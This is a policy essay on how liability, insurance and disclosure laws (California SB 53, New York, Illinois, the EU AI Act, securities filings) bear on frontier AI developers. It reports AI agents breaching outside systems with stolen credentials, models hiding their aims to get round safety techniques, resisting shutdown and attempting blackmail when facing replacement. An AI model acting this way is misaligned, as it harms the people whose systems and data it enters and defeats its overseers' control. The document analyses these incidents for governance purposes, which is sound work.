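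Shavell finds that compulsory insurance gives a company the right incentive to take care if insurers can observe how careful it is. If they can't, the company may take less care than it would without insurance, because the insurer now pays for its accidents. His later paper, *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005), reaches the same conclusion. To judge how careful a frontier developer is, an insurer would need access to its internal tests, training records and security. A law that made insurance compulsory would therefore probably also have to give insurers a right to that information, which is a form of mandatory disclosure.

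**No insurer sells a trillion dollars of cover.** An insurance executive told Hansmann and Kraakman that the most any corporation could buy in 1990, outside specialist markets, was $400 million to $500 million. The Aon executive recently gave the same estimate, before allowing for inflation, of what insurers could absorb from one company's AI loss. An insurer whose policy stops at $500 million expects to pay $500,000 a year for the trillion-dollar accident, which is one two-thousandth of the expected harm, so it won't spend millions investigating the risk.

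Governments can cap liability, as the United States did with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits liability for a nuclear accident to the maximum insurance available to the industry. The cap helps victims get some money quickly, but *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that it does not limit the harm itself. Victims or taxpayers bear the losses above the cap, and neither group can inspect the reactor.

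Hansmann and Kraakman would instead make shareholders pay whatever the company can't, in proportion to their holdings. In the example, $900 billion would be left to pay, so someone with a millionth of the shares would owe $900,000. Investors would start asking how bad an accident could be. But many would go bankrupt before paying in full, and others would try to sell their shares to people with few assets. Hansmann and Kraakman think such evasion would be manageable in most industries, but they weren't considering a trillion-dollar accident.

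A more modest reform would put victims ahead of secured lenders in bankruptcy. If a company had $100 billion in assets and $60 billion in secured loans, this would raise the amount available to victims from $40 billion to $100 billion. It would also give the lenders, who are often the best-informed outsiders, a reason to ask about dangers to other people. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that this reform could work well for many small companies, though they prefer their own proposal. However, victims could never recover more than the company's assets, and no liability rule would help after a catastrophe that left no courts to enforce it.

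Somebody has to prove who caused the harm, so liability works badly when the victim doesn't know whom to sue. Hugging Face needed OpenAI to identify itself, and Services Australia learned of the breach only because OpenAI emailed it. A family harmed by a pathogen might never discover that its maker had used an AI model, let alone which one. If developers expect such harms to stay untraced, even a very large potential fine or damages award won't deter them much.

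Under a negligence rule, victims must also prove that the developer was careless, and most of the facts that would help them are inside the company. According to Axios, OpenAI has since acknowledged that early signals could have triggered a faster response, and that its training may have rewarded some of the behaviour behind the attack. Both admissions would help a plaintiff's lawyer, who could hardly have found either independently. Because such admissions help plaintiffs, the fear of lawsuits may make developers publish less.

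OpenAI stressed that its models had acted without human direction in the hacking event. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected in WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) that switching off safeguards is a human decision. A court applying strict liability wouldn't need to settle this disagreement, but the answer might decide a negligence case.

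Negligence does have one advantage when a company can't pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose a precaution costs the developer in the example $80 million a year and halves the risk. Under strict liability, the precaution lowers the developer's expected payment from $100 million to $50 million, and a $50 million saving doesn't justify the cost. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing, so it saves the whole $100 million and the precaution is worth taking. Shavell shows that, for this reason, negligence often creates a stronger incentive to take care, but a later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that the result can reverse when precautions cost money, as safety testing does.

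But courts would have to know which precautions are reasonable. In a 1932 American case that Kierans and colleagues describe, the court found a tugboat owner at fault for not having a working radio receiver, even though most tugs lacked one, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. A court could hold an AI developer to a similar standard, but only if it could learn what the precaution costs and how well it works. Published safety practices would make this much easier.

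### What voters can do with it

People outside the company can also ask for safety rules. Shavell notes that direct regulation helps when companies can't pay for the harm they might do, because they have to take the required precautions whatever their assets. How much this helps depends on whether the regulator can devise good rules, so legislators and voters need information even about dangers that no lawsuit could compensate.

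Soon after the public heard about the Medicare breach, the Australian government set up a taskforce to look for gaps in the law on reporting, enforcement and cyber defence. It also planned to introduce an AI safety bill by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, which relays ABC's reporting in Russian. The government had wanted such a law before the breach, but its priorities now included developers' responsibility for what their agents do. Government sources thought it unlikely that OpenAI had broken any existing Australian law. If that's right, legislators learned about a gap that private litigation might not have revealed.

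In the 97 days between the breach and its announcement, Australians debated AI policy without knowing the breach had happened. A bank that learned of such an incident under a confidentiality agreement could have charged the developer a higher interest rate or refused it a loan, but the agreement would have prevented the bank from telling a senator.

Most voters won't read a system card. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter has even less reason than a customer to study the subject. Voters depend on journalists, campaigners and opposition politicians to read the documents for them, much as small suppliers depend on credit agencies to read company accounts. Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare breach became public because one senator, Fatima Payman, asked for them.

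Publicity can also mislead voters. They may overestimate how often agents misbehave, because a breach of a government health portal is easier to remember than a figure like "billions of runs". They may also underestimate a danger that hasn't yet made headlines. Regular incident counts would help with the first problem if they included the number of runs and the share that the developer checked. To address the second, legislators need test results from before anything goes wrong. Information Age's timeline contains none, because nobody in the Australian government had any to send.

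## What must frontier developers already publish or report?

Australia had no law requiring OpenAI to send it test results. California and the European Union do require frontier developers to disclose some safety information, and New York and Illinois will too starting in 2027. The American laws require disclosure to the public or to a state office. The EU also requires developers to give some of the information to businesses that build on their models, so its law comes closest to helping counterparties inquire for themselves.

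### Who California's law covers

The main American law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Plural Policy's *SB 53* (2025) records 59 votes to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the final Senate vote. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

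Some duties apply to every frontier developer, including one that has only begun to train its model, but the heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue.

Nearly all the duties concern "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

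- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

The law therefore doesn't cover ordinary unreliability. It probably wouldn't cover a model that gave dangerous medical advice to 10,000 people, one at a time, because there would be no single incident and the model would have done none of the three things. A fall in the developer's share price doesn't count as property damage either.

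### Developers write the rules they must follow

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has a dangerous capability, what protections it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it secures unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of internal use. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

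The statute doesn't set capability thresholds or require any particular response when a model crosses one, so a developer could set its own thresholds very high and still comply. But once a developer publishes a commitment, breaking it violates state law, which is a change from the voluntary frameworks of 2025.

This also rewards vagueness. Suppose one developer commits to halting a release if a model scores above 50% on a named test, and another commits to considering appropriate measures. Anyone with the test results can tell whether the first has kept its word, but it would be very hard to prove that the second hadn't.

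### What has to accompany a release

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified one. A smaller developer's report need contain little more than a product description: the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

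A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can put these in a system card. The statute doesn't define "summary", so a developer could publish a table of scores or perhaps just a paragraph concluding that the model stayed below its thresholds.

Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use. A developer therefore doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a powerful model it keeps for its own research, even if it gives an outside evaluator access.

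### Reports that only the state sees

Large developers must instead send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use to California's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

The California bill's public disclosure rules originally covered assessments of internally used models, but the Legislature amended the bill to remove them and make the summaries confidential. The final law also exempts the summaries from public records requests, so journalists and lenders cannot obtain them that way.

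The duty covers only assessments that exist, so a developer could avoid having anything to summarise by never assessing its internal models. It couldn't safely ignore the subject, though, because its framework must describe how it assesses this risk, and it must follow that framework.

The same office receives reports of critical safety incidents from all frontier developers, large or small. Four kinds of event count:

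- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authority, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

SB 53 requires an incident report for the theft of a model's weights only if the theft causes death or injury, even if the model is the most capable in the world.

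No injuries have been reported from the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, so the breaches would probably count only if OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI itself. Lawyers could argue at length about whether the agents did, and whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

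If the Medicare breach did qualify, OpenAI's 15 days would have run out on 27 August 2026, since it knew about the breach by 12 August. That was two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to emergency officials in California. The statute lets them pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but doesn't require anyone to tell the victim.

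From January 2027, the office must also give the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. An insurer that obtained the report might learn how many incidents the office had reviewed, but not which developer had the most.

### Redactions, employees and fines

A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must keep the unredacted text for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why. A reader who suspects that a developer has redacted embarrassing information by calling it a trade secret has no procedure for challenging the redaction and must rely on the attorney general to act.

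Developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer's employees are the people most likely to notice a lie.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and it can't use a contract to prevent such reports. Employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to investigate. The new protection doesn't cover reports to a newspaper, a customer or the developer's bank. It also doesn't cover contractors, whom the legislature removed from the bill before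 passing it.

Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns, send monthly updates to anyone who raises one, and report the concerns every quarter to officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses. This should help directors who don't know what to ask for, as OpenAI's didn't in 2023.

If an employee sues and shows that reporting probably contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway. The employee can also recover legal fees.

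The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Bad publicity would probably hurt a developer more than the fine. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. It applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that concealed an incident would break the law without risking this fine.

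### New York wants to know within 72 hours

Newsom hoped SB 53 would help shape AI policy "beyond our borders", according to Future of Privacy Forum, and it did so in New York. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of SB 53's definitions and publication duties almost word for word. New York's governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

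The biggest difference is that New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident sooner, within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. The second test makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an internal investigation. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) treats the shorter deadline as a marked departure from California's rule. However, both states define an incident the same way, so New York will hear about the same few events, only sooner.

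New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services. The office will be funded by large developers, who must file a statement with it naming their main owners and contacts, and renew the statement at least every two years. The statement contains nothing about the developers' models. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed.

The office's other powers could matter more. A large developer must report on internal use every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule, whereas in California the developer can set another schedule itself. The New York State Legislature also let the office consider further reporting or publication requirements, including on what developers share after an incident, so the office could ask for new disclosures without another statute.

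Fines rise to $3 million for a repeat violation. The Act has no counterpart to California's whistleblower chapter.

### Illinois sends in an auditor

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Like New York's law, it has a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The law takes effect in January 2027, but some duties start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

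Its main innovation is an annual independent audit of large developers from 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

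The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. A bank or a small customer will then be able to read the conclusions of an auditor who saw the full documents, which California's published frameworks cannot provide.

The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework, published what the law requires and set up adequate internal controls. If the framework allows a great deal of risk, the developer could take that much risk and still pass the audit.

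Before Illinois acted, a California State Assembly committee amended SB 53 to require annual audits from 2030, leaving time for an industry of AI auditors to develop, but the final law left the requirement out. Illinois requires audits from 2028, which gives the industry two years less.

### Europe gives customers a right to ask

The EU's AI Act has a wider reach. Article 53 applies to every "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning a developer that puts one on the market. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

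Under Article 53, a provider must give documentation to businesses that integrate its model into their own AI systems, or *intend* to. A business can therefore ask before it commits itself. The documentation must give it a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and enable it to meet its own duties under the Act. An annex sets the minimum contents, which include:

- the tasks the provider designed the model for, and its acceptable-use policy
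- the model's architecture and number of parameters
- the technical means of integrating it, and how much input it can take
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the provider selected it

This is a hybrid of mandatory disclosure and private inquiry. The customer has a legal right to certain information without having to bargain for it, and can ask for more where it needs more. The law doesn't require the documents to be posted on a public website.

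In an ordinary negotiation, a ten-person Dutch firm that wants to build a clinic appointment system on a frontier model would get whatever information the developer gives everyone. Article 53 gives it the same basic right to information as a multinational. If the developer refuses, the firm can complain to the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has opened a channel specifically for downstream providers to report suspected violations.

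The Act doesn't set a number of days for answering requests, but the Code of Practice does. Companies can use this voluntary document to demonstrate compliance, and its signatories promise to publish contact details for requests and to supply necessary additional information within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta didn't sign. A firm building on a Meta model still has the legal right to documentation, but Meta hasn't promised to answer follow-up questions within two weeks.

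These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

The right covers what a customer needs to build its product safely and legally. The Dutch firm can ask how the model handles Dutch or what it tends to get wrong. The firm would struggle to argue that it needs to know how the developer protects its weights or how an unreleased model behaved in testing. The provider can also protect its trade secrets.

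Lenders, insurers and investors get no documentation under this provision. Neither does a company that uses a chatbot without building its own system, even if it has more staff and more money at stake than the Dutch firm.

### What reaches the AI Office

The AI Office can get far more information than a downstream provider can. A model's developer must draw up technical documentation, including on training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the Office on request. If the model poses systemic risk, Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, secure it, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the risks the Commission has in mind. They include weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks, as in California, but also harmful manipulation and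 threats to fundamental rights. Unlike American laws, Article 55 requires the tests as well as the report.

The code's safety chapter fills in the details. Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework without redactions, and normally a detailed report on each new model before they release it. They report serious incidents on a sliding scale:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
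- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

So a developer that has signed the code should report a theft of weights to the AI Office within five days, even if the theft hurts nobody. California's incident rule does not cover such a theft.

Much less reaches the public. Every provider must publish a summary of the content it used for training, mainly so that copyright holders can see whether it used their work. Signatories publish shortened versions of their frameworks and model reports only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. California, by contrast, requires developers to publish a summary of risk assessments with every release, whether or not they think the public needs it.

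### Enforcement begins with questions

The AI Office could not investigate or fine model providers until 2 August 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with $60 billion in turnover, 3% is $1.8 billion, or 1,800 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

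Within weeks, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, though sources differ on the date. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, and Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) gives 1 September.

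Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. The other concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, although a Commission vice-president reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. A provider risks a fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and the AI Office can evaluate the model if the answers are inadequate.

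*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. There have apparently been no fines under these rules yet.

Neither the public nor downstream providers know what most of the companies answered, though a developer's reply on monitoring or outside evaluation would be very useful to those providers.

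### Who gets what

The table shows who receives the main kinds of information under the laws in force in late 2026, plus the Illinois audit. "Code" marks a commitment that only signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have made. The last column lists information that nobody receives automatically, although the AI Office could demand some of it.

| Information | Public | Regulator | Downstream provider | Nobody |
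|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes, with redactions (California) | Unredacted version (Code) | Nothing extra | Drafts and internal objections |
| Risk tests on a released model | Summary (California) | Detailed report (Code) | General capabilities and limits (EU) | Raw results |
| Risks of internal use | General approach only (California) | Summary, usually every three months (California) | Nothing | The full assessments |
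| Serious incidents | Nothing about individual cases | Individual reports (California, EU) | Nothing | Near misses outside the legal definitions |
| Theft of weights that injures nobody | Nothing | Report within five days (Code) | Nothing | Theft from a developer outside the Code, in most cases |
| Training data | Summary (EU) | Documentation on request (EU) | Type and origin (EU) | The data itself |
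| Faults found and fixed during training | Nothing specific | Whatever the documentation covers (EU) | Nothing specific | Most of the record |
| Compliance audit | Redacted report (Illinois, from 2028) | Redacted report (Illinois, from 2028) | Nothing extra | The auditor's notes |

Downstream providers get useful information about how a model works but very little about how dangerous it is. They depend on what developers publish to learn more about the dangers, and the quality of those publications varies a good deal.

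### Washington has no rule of its own

No federal statute specifically requires frontier developers to publish or report safety information. The Trump administration has directed much of its effort at state laws instead.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 that December. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

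The task force began work in January 2026, but other parts of the plan had stalled by May, as National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes. In March the White House published a policy framework that asked Congress for a national standard but did not itself override any state law. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal law already overrides parts of laws like Colorado's AI Act.

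Courts have had little chance to test any of this, and the three frontier laws still stand. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's law, but Colorado replaced it before a judge ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The most important bill for disclosure is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It grew out of a 269-page draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft required audits every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the July bill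 would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside verification.

As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties in these areas. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would let stronger state laws survive. She hasn't released the full text. Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress in the November elections, with a House majority of at least 259 to 173 according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so the revised approach looks more likely than the original. But if a bill hasn't passed by early January, it lapses and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

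In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, as Mills reports. The same month, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

### Should one federal rule replace the states'?

Supporters of a single rule argue mainly from cost. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. The CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal budget about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, and most of the projected savings are extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

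The cost argument is currently weak for frontier disclosure. Most state AI bills don't address catastrophic risk, and the three laws that do are close copies of one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory template. A developer can publish one framework and one transparency report for all three states, and sending every incident report within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that OpenAI has endorsed the states' approach as the basis for a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism".

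California and New York allow their agencies to accept an equivalent or stricter federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own. Illinois has a similar provision that also requires equivalent audits.

The argument could become much stronger, because New York's new office may add requirements and other states are likely to write their own laws. If five states each required a different test for the same danger, developers would waste money and readers would find the results harder to compare.

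Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) argues that large companies with big legal departments can manage a complicated mix of state laws while start-ups can't, and suggests remembering this when Anthropic calls for regulation. That's a fair warning about AI laws in general, but the frontier laws reserve their expensive duties for large developers. A start-up that can afford to train a model above the computing threshold can also afford to publish the model's release date and intended uses.

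A better argument for a federal rule is that catastrophes cross state borders. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, accepts it even though he opposes broad federal pre-emption (the overriding of state law). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his argument in a December debate that Washington should handle catastrophic risks while states keep control of matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety online. Federal agencies also have the classified knowledge of weapons that a state emergency office lacks.

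But Fiefia wants states to act while Congress doesn't, and he plans to reintroduce his own bill, which would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. He objected to a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". A freeze would be especially harmful if the federal rule had a gap, such as the missing duty to report a theft of weights, because no state could fill it until the freeze ended.

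Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that only Congress can override state laws, not the president or the Federal Trade Commission. He wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who favors lighter regulation, also says in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) that the authority ultimately lies with Congress.

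Trahan's revised bill would set a federal minimum, or "floor", and let states go further. That protects the public from a weak federal law but gives companies less of the uniformity they want. Courts would also have to decide which rules are more protective, which could be difficult. For example, federal law might require incident reports within 24 hours but keep them secret, while a state allows 15 days and then publishes them. A regulator trying to contain an incident would prefer the federal rule, but a hospital deciding whether to keep using the model would prefer the state's.

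## Does securities law give outsiders what they need?

Congress is debating a federal rule for frontier AI, but US securities law already requires some developers to publish a great deal. Companies that sell shares to the public must tell buyers what could hurt the investment. To meet this requirement, Anthropic published 93 pages of warnings and admissions in October 2026, many of them about its own models.

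### When a company has to publish

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company must register its shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells them to the public. The registration statement, usually a Form S-1, includes audited accounts, details of important contracts and "risk factors". Anyone can read it for free, whether or not they plan to buy shares.

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires a public company to file an annual report (Form 10-K), quarterly reports (Form 10-Q), and a short notice (Form 8-K) within four business days of certain events, such as a bankruptcy.

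Private companies can avoid nearly all of securities law's disclosure requirements. An exemption called Regulation D lets them raise unlimited sums from "accredited" investors, meaning institutions and people with high incomes or substantial wealth. A private company with more than $10 million in assets has to register only when it reaches 2,000 shareholders of record, or 500 who aren't accredited.

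*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) explains why even a very large company may never reach those numbers. The JOBS Act of 2012 raised the main threshold from 500 holders to 2,000 and stopped counting employees who receive shares as pay. An investment vehicle counts as a single holder, so fifty vehicles with 200 investors each could put 10,000 people's money into a developer and add only 50 to the count. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised more than $50 billion of venture capital in 2025, when all three were private. The laws against fraud covered them, but they didn't have to publish accounts or risk factors.

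### What a reasonable investor would want to know

Much of what a company has to disclose depends on whether it is material. The Supreme Court defined materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over what TSC had told its shareholders before they voted on selling the company's assets. The Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider it important. It rejected a lower court's test, which asked only whether a reasonable shareholder *might*. The Court worried that under the looser test, managers afraid of lawsuits would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

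*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) dealt with events that may never happen. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly and falsely denied three times that it was in merger talks. Shareholders who sold before the merger, and so missed the higher price, sued. The Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and magnitude, judged against the company's activity as a whole.

Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and has a 1% chance of an accident that would halve its value. The expected loss is 0.01 × $500 billion, or $5 billion, which most investors would consider important. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is $500,000, and a reasonable investor could ignore it. Courts don't apply a formula this mechanically, but the reasoning suits AI, where the worst outcomes are improbable and enormous. But because a share can't fall below zero, the calculation leaves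 out any damage beyond the company's own ruin.

Securities law judges whether an event is material by comparing it with the whole company, so the same safety failure can be material for one developer and not for another. A fault that forced Anthropic to withdraw its best model would threaten most of its revenue. Google's parent company, Alphabet, could lose a Gemini model for a month and still earn most of its money from advertising.

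The Court added in *Basic* that silence isn't misleading unless the company has a duty to speak. A company can therefore keep a material fact secret if no form requires it to disclose the fact and leaving it out doesn't make anything the company has published misleading.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's public registration statement of 26 October 2026 is the first from a company whose main business is frontier AI. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story, reports that risk factors fill 93 of the statement's 335 pages. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had 38 pages of risk factors out of more than 250.

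Most of what Anthropic wrote about its models warns of things that could happen. Some of it reports things that have happened, which is more useful to an outsider. The table separates the two, using passages from the Associated Press story, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, which carries a Reuters report.

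| Subject | What could happen | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" | Four of Anthropic's models got into outside computer systems during tests |
| Misuse | People could use the models for weapons, cyberattacks or surveillance | Attackers have used AI to find vulnerabilities and write malware |
| Theft | Foreign states, hackers or insiders could steal models and data | Anthropic delayed training a new base model by more than a month to improve its defences |
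| Models that help build models | Flaws could pass into later models and be hard to detect | Claude models write a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and do more of its research |
| Safety testing | Anthropic's measurements of how well its models are aligned could become less reliable | The models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims |

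The break-ins get the most detail. An outside partner's mistake had left a test environment connected to the internet. In one case, an early version of a model, faced with an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to someone else's system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened one person's private data. The sessions lasted 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected and had found no sign that the models were coordinating or trying to evade human oversight. It didn't name the victims.

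It isn't always clear whether Anthropic is describing something it observed or something that could happen. Reuters reporters who saw an earlier draft wrote that models "could" resist shutdown and behave in ways resembling blackmail. Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA*, based on the public version, reports that Anthropic had observed both. An investor assessing the risk would want to know whether the behavior occurred and, if so, how often and in what kind of test.

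Anthropic had already answered some of those questions in its system cards. The May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model learned that its operators planned to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model attempted blackmail in 84% of the runs, even when its replacement was supposed to share its values. The registration statement gives investors a shorter and vaguer account of this subject than the one Anthropic published 17 months earlier.

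The break-ins probably weren't new either. They look much like the ones Anthropic had announced in July, though Reuters called them previously undisclosed, so the filing may have added only details. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the pause eight weeks before the filing.

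The delay to the new base model is a better example of what securities law can add. A month without training can mean a later release and less revenue, which is why it belongs among the risk factors. The public also learns from the disclosure that Anthropic thought its defences against theft were too weak for the model it was about to build. A system card describes a finished model, so it isn't an obvious place to report that training began late.

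Outsiders may not find the numbers they want in a securities filing. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the earlier draft did not give Anthropic's spending on safety research. That same month, Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July.

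The passages journalists have quoted don't give a probability for catastrophe either, although Nolan notes that Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. His estimate covers all AI, not just Anthropic's models. Still, under the reasoning in *Basic*, a chief executive's view that everything has at least a one in ten chance of becoming worthless would seem hard to leave out. Anthropic did acknowledge that people inside the company share the concern.

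A reader who wants a rating of the danger has to turn to Anthropic's Risk Report, a separate document on the dangers of its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk after the recent incidents, while maintaining that its arguments probably still supported "very low". A reader can dispute that judgement, which is hard to do with a statement that harm may occur.

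### The cost of getting it wrong

A registration statement carries heavy liability, which a system card mostly lacks. Under section 11 of the 1933 Act, people who bought shares in the offering can sue if the statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact it should have included. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. They can generally recover the fall in the share price since they bought, minus any part the company can show had another cause.

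Anthropic and its selling shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares in the offering, so a false statement that cost buyers $10 a share could lead to claims of up to $11.3 billion. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. If violations of the two laws were equally easy to prove, Anthropic's lawyers would spend far more time on the registration statement than on its SB 53 disclosures.

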